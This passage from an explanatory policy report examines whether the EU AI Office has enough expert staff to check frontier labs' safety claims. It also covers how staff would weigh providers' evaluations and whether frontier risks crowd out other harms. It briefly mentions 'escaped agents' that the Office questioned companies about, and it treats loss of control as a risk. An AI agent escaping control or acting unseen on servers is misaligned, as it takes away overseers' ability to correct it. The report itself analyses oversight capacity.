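The main objection to relying on providers' evidence is that staff must be able to tell good evidence from bad. Providers can be fined for misleading answers, but only if staff notice that the answers are misleading.

Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that even full access may not be enough, because the Office enforces the law using definitions it hardly controls. Each provider decides what counts as "safe", what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. These decisions shape the result, but the law doesn't require providers to disclose them as decisions, and providers' reports are hard to compare.

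Suppose two developers both report that their model gives novices no meaningful help in making a pathogen. One spent three days testing the model with a set of standard questions, while the other spent three months, hired biologists and attacked the model's safeguards with automated tools. Both reports could be honest by their developers' own standards, but only the second would be of much use to the Office. An experienced evaluator would immediately ask about the difference in testing, whereas someone who had never run such a test might give the two reports equal weight.

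Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make providers' choices visible without dictating them. This could help a small office, because staff could quickly see which developer had stopped testing early. Somebody would still need the expertise to decide which choices belong in the taxonomy, and the Office would still have to judge whether a test was good enough, since a provider could accurately describe a weak one.

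She also mentions a Hungarian proposal to place EU safety teams inside frontier companies. This would solve part of the information problem, but it would take many staff. Placing two officials in each of five companies would use ten of the unit's 38 staff, and perhaps half of those who can evaluate a model. Officials who spent years inside one company might also come to share its outlook.

Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher who used to work at Google DeepMind, told the publication Transformer that rule-makers need people who understand in detail how developers train and deploy models, because otherwise they can't set a sensible compute threshold or specify what an auditor should be able to inspect. On this view, the Office needs expertise before any case begins, when it decides what to ask for.

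The Office does not need to match the companies' capacity, because checking a claim usually takes less work than producing it. UK AISI's specialists have shown that a small team can expose a weak safeguard in an afternoon. The disagreement is about how many claims the Office must be able to check itself before providers expect false ones to be caught. Nobody who has published a staffing target appears to have tried to work that out. A useful estimate would be based on the number of models and areas of risk, and on how often the Office would repeat a provider's tests. Pour Demain may have done something similar, but its figure has been repeated without the method behind it.

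### The Commission's answer

The Commission has defended the Office mostly by listing its resources. Virkkunen cited the size and technical background of the staff when she answered the Parliament in June 2026, Agence Europe reported. At the end of July, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* also cited the scientific panel, Abate's appointment and the new online tools for reporting infringements.

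These resources are real, but critics ask whether they are enough for the work. The panel's members have other jobs, and Abate had only just started. The July statement also says that effective enforcement will depend on member states giving their national authorities adequate resources. That applies to most AI systems but not to general-purpose models, which national authorities don't supervise.

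The Commission came closest to a direct answer in November 2025, when it requested more posts only for its new tasks under the Digital Omnibus and called its staff sufficient for the rest, including frontier models. Its critics flatly disagree about frontier models. The Commission's view may have been defensible at the time, but it does not appear to have published a new assessment since the incidents of 2026. Uuk reported that by October it faced criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

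The Commission's case on expertise is somewhat better than its critics allow. Delescluse has no direct experience in AI safety and spent much of his career on telecoms policy and roaming charges. But tportal reports that he has a doctorate in neuroscience, so he has some familiarity with experimental evidence.

### Whether frontier risks crowd out other harms

Some critics worry more about what the Office's staff will spend their time on than about its size. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Dagens PS that the Commission must resist putting all its supervisory resources into cybersecurity and loss of control. She thinks the Office should cover the whole range of risks rather than focus on those in the headlines.

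The Grok images harmed people in 2026, while a loss of control with mass casualties remains a possibility. Discrimination and misuse of personal data also rarely produce a single incident dramatic enough to make a commissioner demand answers within days.

Touzet would put the most capable models first, but she shares part of this worry. She told Soares that cyber risks might be a sensible place to start, but warned against neglecting biological risks and loss of control just because no visible "warning shot" had occurred. Both women object to an office that sets its priorities by the news, but they differ over how much of a small staff should work on dangers that have not yet caused great harm.

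The Office's first months lend a little support to Lazaro Cabrera's concern. The largest batch of formal requests, to more than 30 companies, was about copyright and training data. But the follow-up questions in the autumn and a special meeting of the scientific panel were about escaped agents. Asking for a missing summary takes far less expert time than working out what an agent did on a company's servers, so the number of requests probably understates the attention given to frontier risks.

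The staffing targets differ in how they would divide people between advanced models and other work. Voss wrote that most of his proposed 200 staff should work on the most advanced models. Pour Demain's 160 would all work on general-purpose models, and if the Commission reached that number by moving people from the compliance unit's other tasks, work on the rest of the AI Act would suffer. Bengio and Schaake, who are known for warning about catastrophic risks, would put half of their 200 in the safety unit and leave 100 for everything else, nearly three times as many as the compliance unit had in July 2026.
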